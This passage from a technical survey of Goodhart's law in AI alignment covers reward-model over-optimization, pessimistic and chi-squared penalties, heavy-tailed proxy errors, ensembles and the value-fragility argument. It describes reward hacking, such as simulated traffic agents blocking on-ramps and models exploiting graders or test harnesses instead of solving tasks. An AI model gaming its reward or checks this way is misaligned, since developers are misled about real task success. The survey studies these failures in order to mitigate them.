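The best β is ε/√C. For C = 10 and ε = 0.01, this is 0.0032, and each of the three terms is 0.032. The total is about 0.09, compared with 0.33 for best-of-N with the best N, again ignoring constants. Reaching this total takes a few thousand samples, and using a million would not make the guarantee worse. However, a poor choice of β would make it worse, since the total is just over 1 at β = 0.1 or β = 0.0001. The best β depends on C and ε, which the developer may not know.

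Huang and colleagues tested the method on school mathematics (GSM8K), mathematics and chemistry questions from MMLU, and harder mathematics problems (MATH). For each prompt, they generated about 20,000 responses and resampled from them. The table shows the percentage increase in accuracy over unoptimized Phi-3-Mini with four reward models, from the smallest to the largest. Best-of-N used N = 8,192.

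| Task and method | OASST, 1.4B | Gemma, 2B | Llama, 3B | ArmoRM, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, pessimism | 0.9 | 5.6 | 12.0 | 12.4 |
| GSM8K, best-of-N | −5.6 | 4.1 | 12.1 | 13.1 |
| MMLU, pessimism | −0.7 | 14.3 | 24.5 | 21.1 |
| MMLU, best-of-N | −5.6 | 7.6 | 25.4 | 16.2 |
| MATH, pessimism | 3.4 | 18.4 | 41.5 | 26.7 |
| MATH, best-of-N | 3.3 | 15.4 | 41.7 | 21.7 |

Pessimism did better in eight of the twelve comparisons and lost the other four by less than a point. The clearest difference is on GSM8K with the smallest reward model, where best-of-N did worse than no optimization. Many of the other differences are within the margin of error. The comparison also favours pessimism, because the researchers picked the best β for each case but did not tune N. They suspect the gap is small because these answers are either right or wrong, and best-of-N should do well in that situation.

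### Correlation under a base policy

Mean squared error requires U and V to be on the same scale. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) use correlation, which has no such requirement. They call U an r-correlated proxy if its correlation with V is r > 0 over the states and actions that a base policy visits. They call it reward hacking when optimizing such a proxy gives a lower true reward than the base policy. In their traffic simulation, for example, the proxy is average speed and the true reward is low commuting time. The two are correlated in ordinary driving, but the optimized cars block the on-ramps so that highway traffic moves freely, and the drivers on the ramps wait indefinitely.

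Their theorem is again an application of Cauchy–Schwarz. Rescale U and V so that each has mean 0 and variance 1 under the base policy. Then U = r·V + √(1 − r²)·Z, where Z also has mean 0 and variance 1 and is uncorrelated with V. Moving to a policy π can raise the average of Z by at most √χ², where χ² is the divergence of π from the base policy. Therefore

gain in V ≥ (1/r)·[gain in U − √((1 − r²)·χ²)]

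This guarantee requires a high r, and a higher one under stronger optimization. For a 0.1-quantilizer with normally distributed scores, the gain in U is 1.75 and χ² is 9. If r = 0.9, true reward rises by at least 0.50 standard deviations. If r = 0.8, the bound is slightly below zero, so the policy might be worse than the base. For a 0.01-quantilizer, the bound is −1.86 even at r = 0.9.

When an agent takes many steps, the divergence has to compare how often each policy reaches each state and takes each action there. Comparing only action probabilities is not enough because small changes add up, as they do when a quantilizer chooses repeatedly. In a simulation of insulin treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the base policy's actions but let glucose drift far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost every penalty based only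 on action probabilities fails to give a general lower bound on the gain in true reward.

They also prefer χ² to KL because it penalizes choices that are rare under the base policy much more. If a policy makes a choice 1% of the time, and that is 1,000 times as often as the base policy does, the choice adds about 0.07 to the KL divergence and 10 to the χ² divergence. A KL penalty can therefore allow occasional choices with enormous errors, which matters most when the errors have heavy tails.

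The table gives the median true reward over five training runs in the five environments. In the chat task, a large reward model serves as V and a smaller one as the proxy. Each response in that task is a single step, so the two divergence measures are the same.

| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
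| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Insulin treatment (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Chat | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

Optimizing the proxy without a penalty did much worse than the base policy in all five environments. The χ² penalty improved on the base policy in all of them, although a KL penalty on states did even better in the pandemic simulation, at −10.24. In the chat task, the difference between χ² and KL is small compared with the variation between runs. All these figures use the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward, which a developer who can't observe V could not choose.

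### The worst case over all correlated rewards

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, calculate the exact worst case over all true rewards that have correlation r with the proxy. Let g be the gain in the rescaled proxy. For a policy that does only things the base policy sometimes does,

gain in V ≥ r·g − √(1 − r²)·√(χ² − g²)

This bound differs from the earlier one in the g² under the root. Part of the policy's divergence from the base comes from favouring options with high scores, and the correlation already determines that part's effect on V, so only the rest of the divergence can do unexpected harm.

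In some cases the second term disappears. Suppose the rescaled scores never fall below −2, and a developer makes each response 1 + U/2 times as likely. The proxy gain is then 0.5 and χ² is 0.25, which makes that term zero and the gain in V exactly r/2. Even a correlation of 0.4 guarantees an improvement of 0.2 standard deviations, compared with 0.10 under the earlier bound. The pessimistic policy of Huang and colleagues has this form when β is large enough that no response gets a weight of zero. This modest gain requires no assumption about V beyond the correlation. An agent acting over many steps may have no policy that reweights states and actions in this way.

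Liu and colleagues train agents to maximize the worst case and compare them with agents trained using Laidlaw and colleagues' method. They rescale rewards so that the base policy scores 0.

| Environment | True reward, χ² penalty | True reward, worst-case training | Worst case, χ² penalty | Worst case, worst-case training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 16.9 | 12.7 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic policy | −1.0 | 1.3 | −5.3 million | −63 |
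| Chat | 8.3 | 5.4 | −1.84 | −0.10 |
| Watering tomatoes | 6.3 | 4.6 | −1.51 | −1.37 |

In the insulin simulation, true rewards were similar and the worst case improved from −27.5 to −1.7. Training for the worst case greatly reduced the possible loss in most environments, but it lowered the true reward in three of the four environments in the table. The worst case is still negative in every environment, so correlation alone doesn't guarantee that any of these agents is better than the base policy. Where the agents did improve on the base policy, the true reward function was more favorable to them than the worst one compatible with the correlation.

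A variant of the method gets a stronger result by assuming more about V, namely that the true reward is a sum of known features with unknown, non-negative weights. Its worst case was 0.20 in traffic and 0.65 in the pandemic simulation, both better than the base policy. When the researchers evaluated the same agents on the true reward's actual features, some of which the proxy lacked, the figures fell to −0.12 and −0.17.

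These methods also depend on an estimate of w. A language model gives the probability of each response, but in the other environments a separate network has to learn the ratio from samples, and it has little data in states the base policy rarely visits. Liu and colleagues found that this network was undertrained in the original implementation, which let agents enter states the base policy never reached. The methods also require a value for r, and the guarantee fails if the actual correlation is lower. Liu and colleagues suggest a moderate value when the correlation is unknown.

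### What staying close rules out

If the reference never produces an option, w is infinite for that option and neither inequality gives a bound. Liu and colleagues leave such cases out of their worst-case figures and report how often they occur. In the tomato environment, agents trained with the χ² penalty spent 0.025% of their time in situations that the base policy never produced in a sample of 1,000 runs. If the worst of these situations were worth −1 million, that alone would lower the worst case by 250. For the agents trained on the worst case, the share was 0.001% and the reduction would be about 10.

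For a language model, the bounds are nearly always finite but often useless. If true values run from 0 to 1, the bound √(C·ε²) is useless once it reaches 1, which happens at C = 1/ε², or 10,000 for ε = 0.01. For a policy that samples only from excellent responses, C is 1 divided by the probability that the reference produces an excellent response. So if ε = 0.01 and the reference produces one less than once in 10,000 samples, the bound doesn't guarantee that the optimizer will find one. If the reference produces one only once in 100 million samples, ε would have to be below 0.0001 for the bound to fall below 1.

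The restriction applies to good options as well as bad ones. MIRI gives the example of a system told to reduce cancer rates, which might do so by increasing deaths from another disease. A reference distribution based on human behaviour makes that plan very unlikely, but it also makes a cure that no one has thought of unlikely. If people would propose the cure once in a billion attempts, a 0.01-quantilizer picks it at most once in 10 million.

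A developer who relabels and refits in rounds can also move the reference towards better options by starting each round from the policy that the last one produced. Three rounds that each allow a ratio of 100 could make an option a million times as likely as at the start. Each round needs new judgments, because the error measured under the old reference may grow up to 100-fold in a single round. People must also be able to judge the new options correctly, and Gillen lists among the most important unsolved problems for this approach that training data is restricted to outcomes humans can evaluate.

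## Rare large errors and the strength of selection

The previous section's error bound for best-of-N covers the worst pattern of errors with a given root mean square. When N is 10,000 and the root mean square is 0.01, the bound is 1. If the errors were instead independent normal draws with a standard deviation of 0.01, the largest of 10,000 would be only about 0.04. The difference arises because large errors are much rarer under the normal distribution than in the worst case, so an assumption about the tail of the error distribution can partly replace a limit on the search.

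### Normal and heavy-tailed errors

Suppose V and the error e vary independently across options, each with a normal distribution of mean 0 and variance 1. As in the regressional case described earlier, an option with score u then has an expected true value of u/2. The winner among 1,000 options scores about 4.6 and has a true value of about 2.3, while the best option has a true value of about 3.2. The winner among a million scores about 6.9 and has a true value of about 3.4. The optimizer's curse applies in both cases, but stronger selection still raises the winner's expected true value.

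In the second case, the error has the density (2/π)/(1 + e²)², which also has mean 0 and variance 1. The correlation between U and V is 0.71 in both cases.

| Score u | Expected V, normal error | Expected V, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.24 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.51 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.34 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.42 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 0.20 |

Up to a score of about 3, the second proxy is at least as good as the first. Above that, the expected true value under the second proxy falls back towards 0, the average without selection. An option that scores 20 is almost always an ordinary option with an error near 20. Very high scores are also common enough for a search to find, since about one option in 4,500 scores above 10, compared with fewer than one in a trillion under normally distributed errors.

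A distribution is heavy-tailed if P(error > x)·exp(tx) grows without limit for every t > 0. Power laws and lognormal distributions meet this condition, while normal and exponential ones do not. The effect of selection depends on how heavy the tail of the error e is relative to that of V. If V and e have the same heavy-tailed distribution, the expected true value is still u/2, but only because about half of the top-scoring options have very high true value and the rest are ordinary.

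### Catastrophic Goodhart

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version of the right-hand column. As the score threshold t rises, the expected true value of the options scoring above it returns to the average across all options. The proof assumes that V and e are independent and that V has a finite mean. It also assumes that the error is subexponential, which means that the sum of two independent errors exceeds a very high threshold about twice as often as one error does, and that the tail of V is lighter than the error's by more than a factor of t.

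The proof divides the ways a total can exceed t into four cases. V could be close to t, but an error close to t is much more common. Both could be of intermediate size, which requires two rare events. V could be extremely low, which requires a rare V and an even larger error. In the remaining case, V is ordinary and the error is close to t. The error's tail is so flat there that a slightly higher V hardly improves an option's chance of exceeding t.

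"Catastrophic" here means only that selection achieves nothing. The post *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* shows that when error and true value are independent, selection never does worse on average than a random choice. For any given error x, an option passes if V ≥ t − x, and this condition cannot lower the average of V.

Their other main result concerns a policy kept close to a reference policy by KL divergence. Suppose scores under the reference exceed t with probability 1/t³, for any t above 1. A new policy scores above a million with probability 1 in 100,000 and otherwise behaves like the reference. Its average score is about 15 higher, and its divergence from the reference is only about 0.0003. If the threshold is instead a billion and the probability is 1 in 100 million, the average score is again about 15 higher, but the divergence is only about 0.0000004.

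Raising the probability of a rare set from q to p requires a divergence of about p·log(p/q). To raise the average score by a fixed amount using scores near t, p must be of order 1/t, so the required divergence is of order log(1/q)/t. Under a heavy tail, log(1/q) grows more slowly than t, so this divergence approaches zero as t grows. Under a standard normal distribution, log(1/q) grows like t²/2, and raising the average by 15 requires a divergence of at least 112.

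The same calculation works for language models. Adding a token to a text is deterministic, and the reward depends only on the finished text, so for any distribution over responses there is a policy that produces it. If V is light-tailed, a tiny divergence can barely change its average, so nearly all of the gain in score is error.

| Theorem | How the optimizer selects | Tails | Result | Needs independence? |
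|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | Policy with divergence near 0 | Heavy-tailed U | U can rise without limit | No |
| 2 | Policy with limited divergence | Light-tailed V | V can rise only a limited amount, and hardly at all near 0 | No |
| 4 | KL penalty, relaxed towards 0 | Light-tailed V and e, V unbounded | V rises without limit | Yes |
| 5 | Keeps scores above a threshold | Heavy-tailed e, much lighter V | V returns to its average | Yes |
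| 6 | Keeps scores above a threshold | e lighter than any exponential, V unbounded | V rises without limit | Yes |

Theorems 1 and 3 show that bad policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues expect that under a fixed penalty, score and divergence will more likely grow together, which may allow V to improve. They worry more about developers who hold the divergence at a fixed target. Once the average score is large, making rare exploits more extreme raises it with less divergence than improving the other responses does.

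A bounded reward blocks the effect because a rare response can then contribute very little to the average. If scores span a range of B, Pinsker's inequality limits the gain to B·√(KL/2). With B = 10 and a KL divergence of 0.0003, the gain is at most 0.12, instead of 15. Clipping the reward causes problems when true value is heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues mention a trading agent, which would have no incentive to pursue huge gains or avoid huge losses if its reward did not count them. A bounded proxy may also give its top score to a bad option.

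The positive results are more fragile than the negative ones. Suppose true value V is standard normal and the proxy's error is normal with mean 0 and variance 4. If the two are independent, expected true value at proxy score u is u/5, which grows without limit. Now suppose the error affects only options with V between −1 and 1, and the proxy scores all others exactly. The proxy is more accurate and its error is still unbiased and light-tailed, but a very high score now almost always belongs to an overrated option in that range, so expected true value no longer grows without limit. Kwa and colleagues give its limit as 0, but it is actually 1, because the better options in that range need slightly less error to reach a given score.

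### The tails of two open reward models

Kwa and colleagues then examined two open reward models, an OpenAssistant model based on Pythia 1.4B and Starling 7B-alpha. They used each to score 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 sequences of at most 133 tokens written by Llama 7B-chat. The Pythia model's scores looked roughly normal, as did Starling's scores for Llama's text. Starling's scores for random tokens had one outlier and a heavier tail than a normal distribution, but statistical checks did not settle whether the tail was heavy in the strict sense. Kwa and colleagues consider Starling probably light-tailed for this purpose, because Llama's text is much closer than random tokens to what a policy would write.

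A sample of 16,000 responses can easily miss something that happens less than once in about 5,000. The researchers therefore also ran a gradient-guided search for token sequences that Starling scores highly. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, and its log-probability under Llama was about −1,340. A policy that wrote it 1% of the time would have a divergence of 13.4 and raise the average score by about 0.02. If scores are normally distributed, the same divergence could raise the average by about 5 standard deviations.

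These measurements describe U. The error could be heavy-tailed while U is not, but only if large errors and large true values cancelled out, which Kwa and colleagues think unlikely. Gao and colleagues' earlier finding that true reward fell under strong optimization is a harder problem for the light-tailed picture, because this cannot happen if errors are light-tailed and independent of V. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the error depends on V in practice, though they also think it possible that OpenAI's reward models had heavier tails than the open ones.

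### How bad the outcome can be

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) examines how selective one can be before a proxy stops helping. It calls Goodhart's law weak if the correlation between the proxy U and the true value V falls to about zero among the top-scoring options, and strong if it becomes negative. When V is uniform between 0 and 1 and the error is exponential, the average V of the selected options rises to a plateau as selection becomes stricter. If the error instead follows a power law, that average rises and then falls back to ½, the average over all options.

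In the power-law case, the proxy can stop being informative about V once the fraction of options kept falls below the ratio of the error's standard deviation to V's. For a proxy whose correlation with V is 0.99, this ratio is 0.14, so choosing only from the top 10% may already be too selective. If V and the error are both normally distributed, a proxy with the same correlation stays informative until selection keeps roughly one option in 50 billion.

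The rule of thumb depends on V being bounded. If V follows a power law with a heavier tail than the error's, the correlation among top options approaches 1. If the error has the heavier tail, the correlation turns negative, but in one example this happens only when selection keeps about one option in 4 million.

If the proxy's error depends on the true value V, stronger selection for high proxy scores can lower the V of the selected options without limit. In a worst-case example, −V follows an exponential distribution, and the error has mean zero and the same variance at every value of V, but its tail is heavier for worse options. Very high scores then come from increasingly bad options. Checking the proxy's bias and variance at each level of V would not reveal this problem.

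El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulate a recommender system whose users grow used to what they are shown. In the proxy, users' original tastes are ten times as persistent as they really are. Across 100,000 random settings of the system, the proxy and true value had a correlation of 0.8. The setting with the highest proxy score, 61,099, had a true value of 986, while the best setting had a true value of 56,539. The errors looked heavy-tailed, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang suspect that feedback between an algorithm and its users often produces heavy-tailed errors.

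Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop independence altogether and distinguish four outcomes: none, benign, weak and strong. For normal distributions with mean zero, let a be the variance of V, b the variance of the error and c their covariance. The expected true value at score m is

(a + c)/(a + b + 2c) · m

The labels range roughly from cases where the true value rises as fast as the score to cases where it falls as the score rises. With a = 1, the formula gives an example of each label.

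| Outcome | b | c | Change in V per point of score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: V keeps pace with the score | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Benign: V rises more slowly | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Weak: V stops responding | 4 | −1 | 0 |
| Strong: V falls | 4 | −1.5 | −0.25 |

The numerator, a + c, is the covariance of U and V, so in the normal case optimization does harm only if the proxy is negatively correlated with true value, which an ordinary test would show. A proxy can help at first and harm later only if the tail is of a different kind or the dependence changes as the score rises.

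Lighter error tails aren't always safer either. Majka and El-Mhamdi give a case with exponentially distributed true values in which a lighter error tail lowers true value faster. To see how this can happen, let true value be V = −b, where b is exponential with mean 1, and let the proxy overrate an option by more than x with probability x^(−k − k/(1 + b)), for x above 1. A larger k makes every tail lighter, but worse options always have heavier tails than better ones. Among options that score above a million, the average true value is −6.2 for k = 3 and −12.6 for k = 12, because with lighter tails, decent options almost never score that high and most of those that do are terrible. If a search instead keeps the same tiny fraction of options in both cases, it lowers average true value by about as much in each, because its cutoff score is far higher when k = 3.

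### Over-optimization curves

In 2022, Gao and colleagues ran the experiment that most later measurements follow. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model, the "gold" model, in place of V. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. They then trained proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels, optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy, and tracked the gold model's scores for its responses.

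With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these curves fitted the gold score:

- best-of-N: d·(α − β·d)
- reinforcement learning: d·(α − β·log d)

For α = 1 and β = 0.2, values chosen only for illustration, the best-of-N curve peaks at d = 2.5 (N of about 1,400) with a gain of 1.25. The gain returns to zero at d = 5. Halving β doubles both the peak gain and the d at which it occurs. In the experiments, α and β changed smoothly with proxy size, and larger proxies had a smaller β. For reinforcement learning, α was almost the same at every size.

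Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to N = 60,000. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early and did not improve the gold score at a given divergence, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their training settings.

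Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. They used GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score. The curve's typical error was half that of a quadratic in the divergence. Correcting for response length did not remove the over-optimization and may have made it worse.

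In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) conclude from the tail theorems that the strong outcome is plausibly the default and that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. They call for a principled limit on how far developers optimize general-purpose AI. Their first conclusion goes further than the theorems, which establish harm for certain kinds of dependence but not how common those kinds are. The second is easier to accept. Gao and colleagues predicted a curve in advance, but only because they could compute the gold score at every point they fitted.

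### Newer reward models

Aouad and colleagues repeated the design in 2026 with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and Qwen3 proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then ran best-of-N up to N = 8,192 on 128 new prompts and recorded the highest gold score over all values of N. For the smallest proxy, a linear fit in √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons, explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks. Linear fits in √M and M explained 80% and 57%, respectively.

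Their model explains why more data help so slowly. If every response has an independent, normally distributed true reward, M comparisons carry information about at most 2M responses, and the best of 2M normal draws is at most about √(2·log(2M)) standard deviations above average. This limit rises from 3.8 for 600 comparisons to 5.2 for 300,000, so 500 times as much data raises it by about 37%. This curve fits the results for the larger proxies better than a plain logarithm does, but the two can't be distinguished for the smallest proxy, where log M explained 99.0% of the variation. When the researchers added realistic noise, about a third of the labels flipped, but the growth stayed roughly logarithmic.

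Evidence from 2026 agrees with the earlier measurements of tails. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, note that widely used open reward models often look light-tailed on familiar prompts. To study heavy tails, they had to create them by raising the absolute value of each score to a power of up to 10 while keeping its sign. With the eighth power, scores of 1 and 3 become 1 and 6,561.

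They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the transformed scores and evaluated it with a stronger reward model. Under a KL penalty, training was unstable, and higher proxy scores did not reliably come with higher evaluator scores. Penalties based on Rényi divergence, a family that includes a close relative of the χ² penalty, gave smoother results. Token sequences built to exploit a reward model produced heavy tails without any transformation, and the Rényi penalties also did better than KL in that case.

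Like cubing in the earlier example, the transformation preserves the order of the scores but changes their averages, so it affects reinforcement learning but not best-of-N. A developer can remove a heavy tail in U by rescaling, but rescaling won't help if best-of-N picks bad responses. Zhang, Li and colleagues prove that Rényi penalties and best-of-N keep the average proxy score from exploding. This prevents one symptom of catastrophic Goodhart but doesn't guarantee that true value rises.

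### Reward-model ensembles

Averaging several reward models should shrink large errors if the models make different mistakes. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested this with 25 reward models for each task and model size. They pretrained five models from different random seeds and fine-tuned each five times. The 25 models had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test data. But on two of the tasks, when two models with different pretraining seeds scored the same 16 responses, they gave their highest scores to different responses more than half the time.

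Ensembles of five did better than single models, especially when the members differed in pretraining as well as fine-tuning, but they didn't eliminate the problem. Summarizers optimized for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, those optimized for quality wrote summaries that were too long, and assistants overused formulaic answers. Every member of the ensemble favored each of these patterns.

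Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculate how much shared error costs. If J models have errors with standard deviation σ and average correlation ρ, the variance of the error in their mean score is

σ²·(1/J + ρ·(J − 1)/J)

This equals the variance for J/(1 + (J − 1)·ρ) independent models. With ρ = 0.5, five models give the same variance as 1.7 independent ones, and no number of models gives a lower variance than two independent ones. If the errors also have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, average regret from choosing the best of K responses is at most 2·√(2v·log K), where v is that variance. The table gives this bound for σ = 1 and K = 1,000.

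| Models in the ensemble | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.3 | 5.8 |
| 100 | 0.7 | 5.3 |

The bound grows as the square root of log K, so raising K from 1,000 responses to a million increases it by only 41%. Reducing shared error helps much more than adding similar models.

We can't tell how much error the models share from how much they disagree. Suppose all of them overrate confident answers by the same amount. If confidence really were worth that much, they would give exactly the same scores and have no shared error. Afrin and Shihab use this argument to prove that the models' own scores never determine the shared error, much as agreement on S could not distinguish V from W in the first section. Estimating it requires an outside measure of quality, but if that measure is noisy, its noise can't be distinguished from shared error. They propose using two outside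 measures with independent errors, ideally of different kinds, such as an exact checker and a separate judge, because the noise then drops out of the covariance between the two sets of estimated errors.

### Options that sampling never finds

All these tail conditions describe options drawn from some distribution, usually the reference model's. That suits best-of-N, which only returns options it has drawn, but reinforcement learning can favor options that sampling would practically never produce. The sequence that Kwa and colleagues found by search has a probability of about 10⁻⁵⁸² under Llama, so no feasible number of samples would include it. Yet a policy could write it 1% of the time at a divergence of 13.4. This sequence scored only modestly above average. If an equally rare sequence scored 1,000 standard deviations above average, a policy that wrote it 1% of the time would gain 10 standard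 deviations. That is about twice what a normal distribution allows at that divergence, even though the scores of samples from the reference model would still look normally distributed.

Afrin and Shihab extend their bound to a search that uses earlier scores to choose what to try next, but they have to assume that errors stay centred on zero and light-tailed given all earlier results. A search that finds a flaw in the proxy and returns to it breaks this assumption. Lambert describes such behaviour in current training on tasks with automatic checks, where models exploit the grader or the test harness instead of solving the task. A developer could measure the grader's errors on thousands of honest attempts without learning how it scores attempts to fool it.

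## Whether human values meet the assumptions

Tests on S can't show whether V meets the conditions behind these bounds, so arguments on either side have to rest on more general claims about values. The best-known argument that V doesn't meet them comes from a 2009 essay. In most replies, writers accept that values are complicated but dispute how hard they are for a model to learn, or whether an agent has to optimize them in the way feared in the essay.

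### The fragility argument

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that a future could be worth almost nothing if the goals shaping it leave out just one important part of human values. An agent with every human value except boredom might replay one highly optimized experience forever. An agent that values the feeling of discovery but not actual discovery might produce only the feeling. An agent that places no value on subjective experience might make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them, although Yudkowsky is unsure whether this last case is possible. He claims only that several such omissions would each be ruinous.

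The argument has four premises, each of which denies something that earlier bounds assumed.

| Premise | Assumption it denies |
|---|---|
| Values have many parts | V belongs to a class of limited capacity |
| A proxy omits or misweights some of them | Data from S determine what each part contributes |
| A strong optimizer reaches extreme options | The search stays near the reference distribution |
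| At the extremes, the error outweighs what the proxy gets right | Slopes are limited, or large errors are rare enough |

Few people dispute that values have many parts. Yudkowsky's page *Complexity of value* expresses this idea in terms of algorithmic information, saying that an AI needs a large amount of data in its utility function to do the right things without observing humans further. But a complicated function can still be robust. If V is a sum of a million parts and each contributes at most a millionth of the total, omitting one lowers the total by at most a millionth.

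*An even deeper atheism* (Carlsmith, 2024) quotes an argument by Yudkowsky for the premise about omissions. Reality corrects a false belief because the belief leads to wrong predictions, but nothing similar corrects a value function that is right on the test cases and wrong elsewhere. This is the argument about V and W from the first section, and it is sound as long as people judge only options in S.

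The premise about extreme options requires the model to be competent as well as to have a flawed goal. Dragan (2024), in *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, considers it a crux whether models can pursue goals coherently in situations unlike their training. A model that becomes confused in such situations will not reach the options its proxy overrates most.

The argument depends most on the last premise, which has the least support. Carlsmith finds that the closest thing to a formal argument for this premise is the extremal variant of Goodhart's law. If the correlation between proxy and true value disappears in a large enough search space, a maximal proxy score gives no information about true value, and the chosen option is worth as much on average as a random one. Carlsmith adds that the argument needs a much fuller account of when and why the correlation breaks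 down. The tail theorems in the previous section give one such condition, which is independent errors with a much heavier tail than V.

Yudkowsky's examples also count against a slope limit under some measures of distance. If distance depends only on what people feel, a real discovery and a perfect illusion of one are zero distance apart, so anyone who values them differently has a V with no finite Lipschitz constant.

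### Omitted, misweighted and added parts

How much value is lost to a flaw in the proxy depends on the kind of flaw and on how the parts of value combine. Suppose an agent divides 10 units of a resource among ten parts of value. If the parts multiply, V is the geometric mean of the ten amounts, so a future that lacks one part is worth nothing. If they add, V is the average of their square roots. In both cases the best division gives each part 1 unit, and V is 1. The table shows V when the agent maximizes a proxy that has the same form but one flaw.

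| Flaw in the proxy | V if parts multiply | V if parts add |
|---|---|---|
| One part has half its proper weight | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| One worthless part counts as much as a real one | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| One part has 1% of its proper weight | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| One part is missing | 0 | 0.95 |

Only a complete omission from a multiplicative V is ruinous here, and all three of Yudkowsky's examples are such omissions. *On the fragility of values* argues that an agent that maximizes the correct value function plus an unrelated one will still produce a good world if the two are on suitable scales. Values are therefore fairly robust once fully specified, and the fragile stage is defining them in the first place.

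The table assumes that no part can fall below zero. If lowering an omitted attribute further and further below zero keeps freeing resources, as in the model of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, an additive V can lose much more than the table shows.

A learned proxy probably won't omit boredom, since people's choices reveal it constantly. An omission is harder to rule out when two features nearly always occur together. People who feel that they have helped a friend usually have helped, so ordinary data may not show how much people value the feeling and how much they value the help. The proxy could give all the weight to the feeling and still fit the data almost as well.

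### The same argument between people

If small differences in values were always ruinous under strong optimization, they would also be ruinous between people. Carlsmith has friends who see nothing wrong with repeating an optimal experience or living in an experience machine. By Yudkowsky's standard, their ideal futures would be nearly worthless. Carlsmith also quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who observes that moral theories agree about theft and charity because people built them to fit such cases, but recommend completely different things at the extremes. For example, classical utilitarians want as much happiness as possible, whereas negative utilitarians care only about reducing suffering and might prefer an empty universe.

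*Value fragility and AI takeover* (Carlsmith, 2024) defines value fragility as the claim that slightly different value systems lead in importantly different directions under extreme optimization. One could conclude from the general argument for this claim that most people's ideal futures would be almost worthless to one another, or that the argument proves too much. Carlsmith expects many people's ideal futures to be far better than a universe of paperclips, the standard example of a worthless outcome. He points out that value fragility fails for some pairs of value systems. If one agent gives some weight to what another values, its ideal future may be good for both. In the table above, even 1% of the proper weight preserves most of the value.

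These disagreements also make V harder to define. If people's judgments of ordinary cases fit several moral theories, and reflection leads different people to different theories, their values may not define a single V for extreme options. A bound on the distance between U and V means little where V has no definite value.

### Values among the concepts a model already has

V might be complicated in absolute terms but simple for a model that already understands people. John Wentworth defends this possibility in *Alignment By Default* (2020). Trees are complicated too, yet in many neural networks a single neuron, or a direction in the space of a few neurons, responds to trees. Wentworth explains this by calling "tree" a natural abstraction, which keeps the information about a tree that is relevant to things far away and discards details such as the positions of its molecules. He gave about a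 70% chance that a broad class of predictive models also contains a simple representation of human values.

This amounts to an assumption of limited capacity, measured in the model's own concepts. Suppose a model has a million concepts that could serve as a value function, and each wrong one disagrees with V on half of all comparisons. Thirty correct comparisons would then probably rule out all the wrong ones.

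Some wrong concepts, however, are much closer to V. One is whatever process produced the labels, including the raters' mistakes. If this process disagrees with V on 1% of comparisons, there is a 74% chance that thirty comparisons contain no disagreement, in which case both V and the process fit the data. With a thousand comparisons, that chance falls to 0.004%, so the data will almost certainly favor the labelling process, which explains every label. Wentworth accepts that the method works only if the data are good enough to point to values but too poor to reveal how people collected them. He thinks such data may not exist. He estimated a 10–20% chance of success even if values have a simple representation, and about 10% overall.

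*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives exact conditions under which two agents must share a concept. The two agents make the same predictions about a pair of observations, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different hidden variables. Each agent's variable must account for everything the observations have in common, so that X₁ and X₂ are independent given its value. The first agent's variable is then guaranteed to be a function of the second's if and only if it can be determined from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone.

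Temperature meets these conditions in a gas at equilibrium. Any large region of the gas reveals the temperature, and given the temperature, the details of separate regions are independent. The "if" direction holds because any variable that explains the connection between the two observations must contain whatever each observation reveals, so the second agent's variable contains it. The "only if" direction holds because the second agent could use either X₁ or X₂ as the hidden variable, so the first agent's variable must be a function of each.

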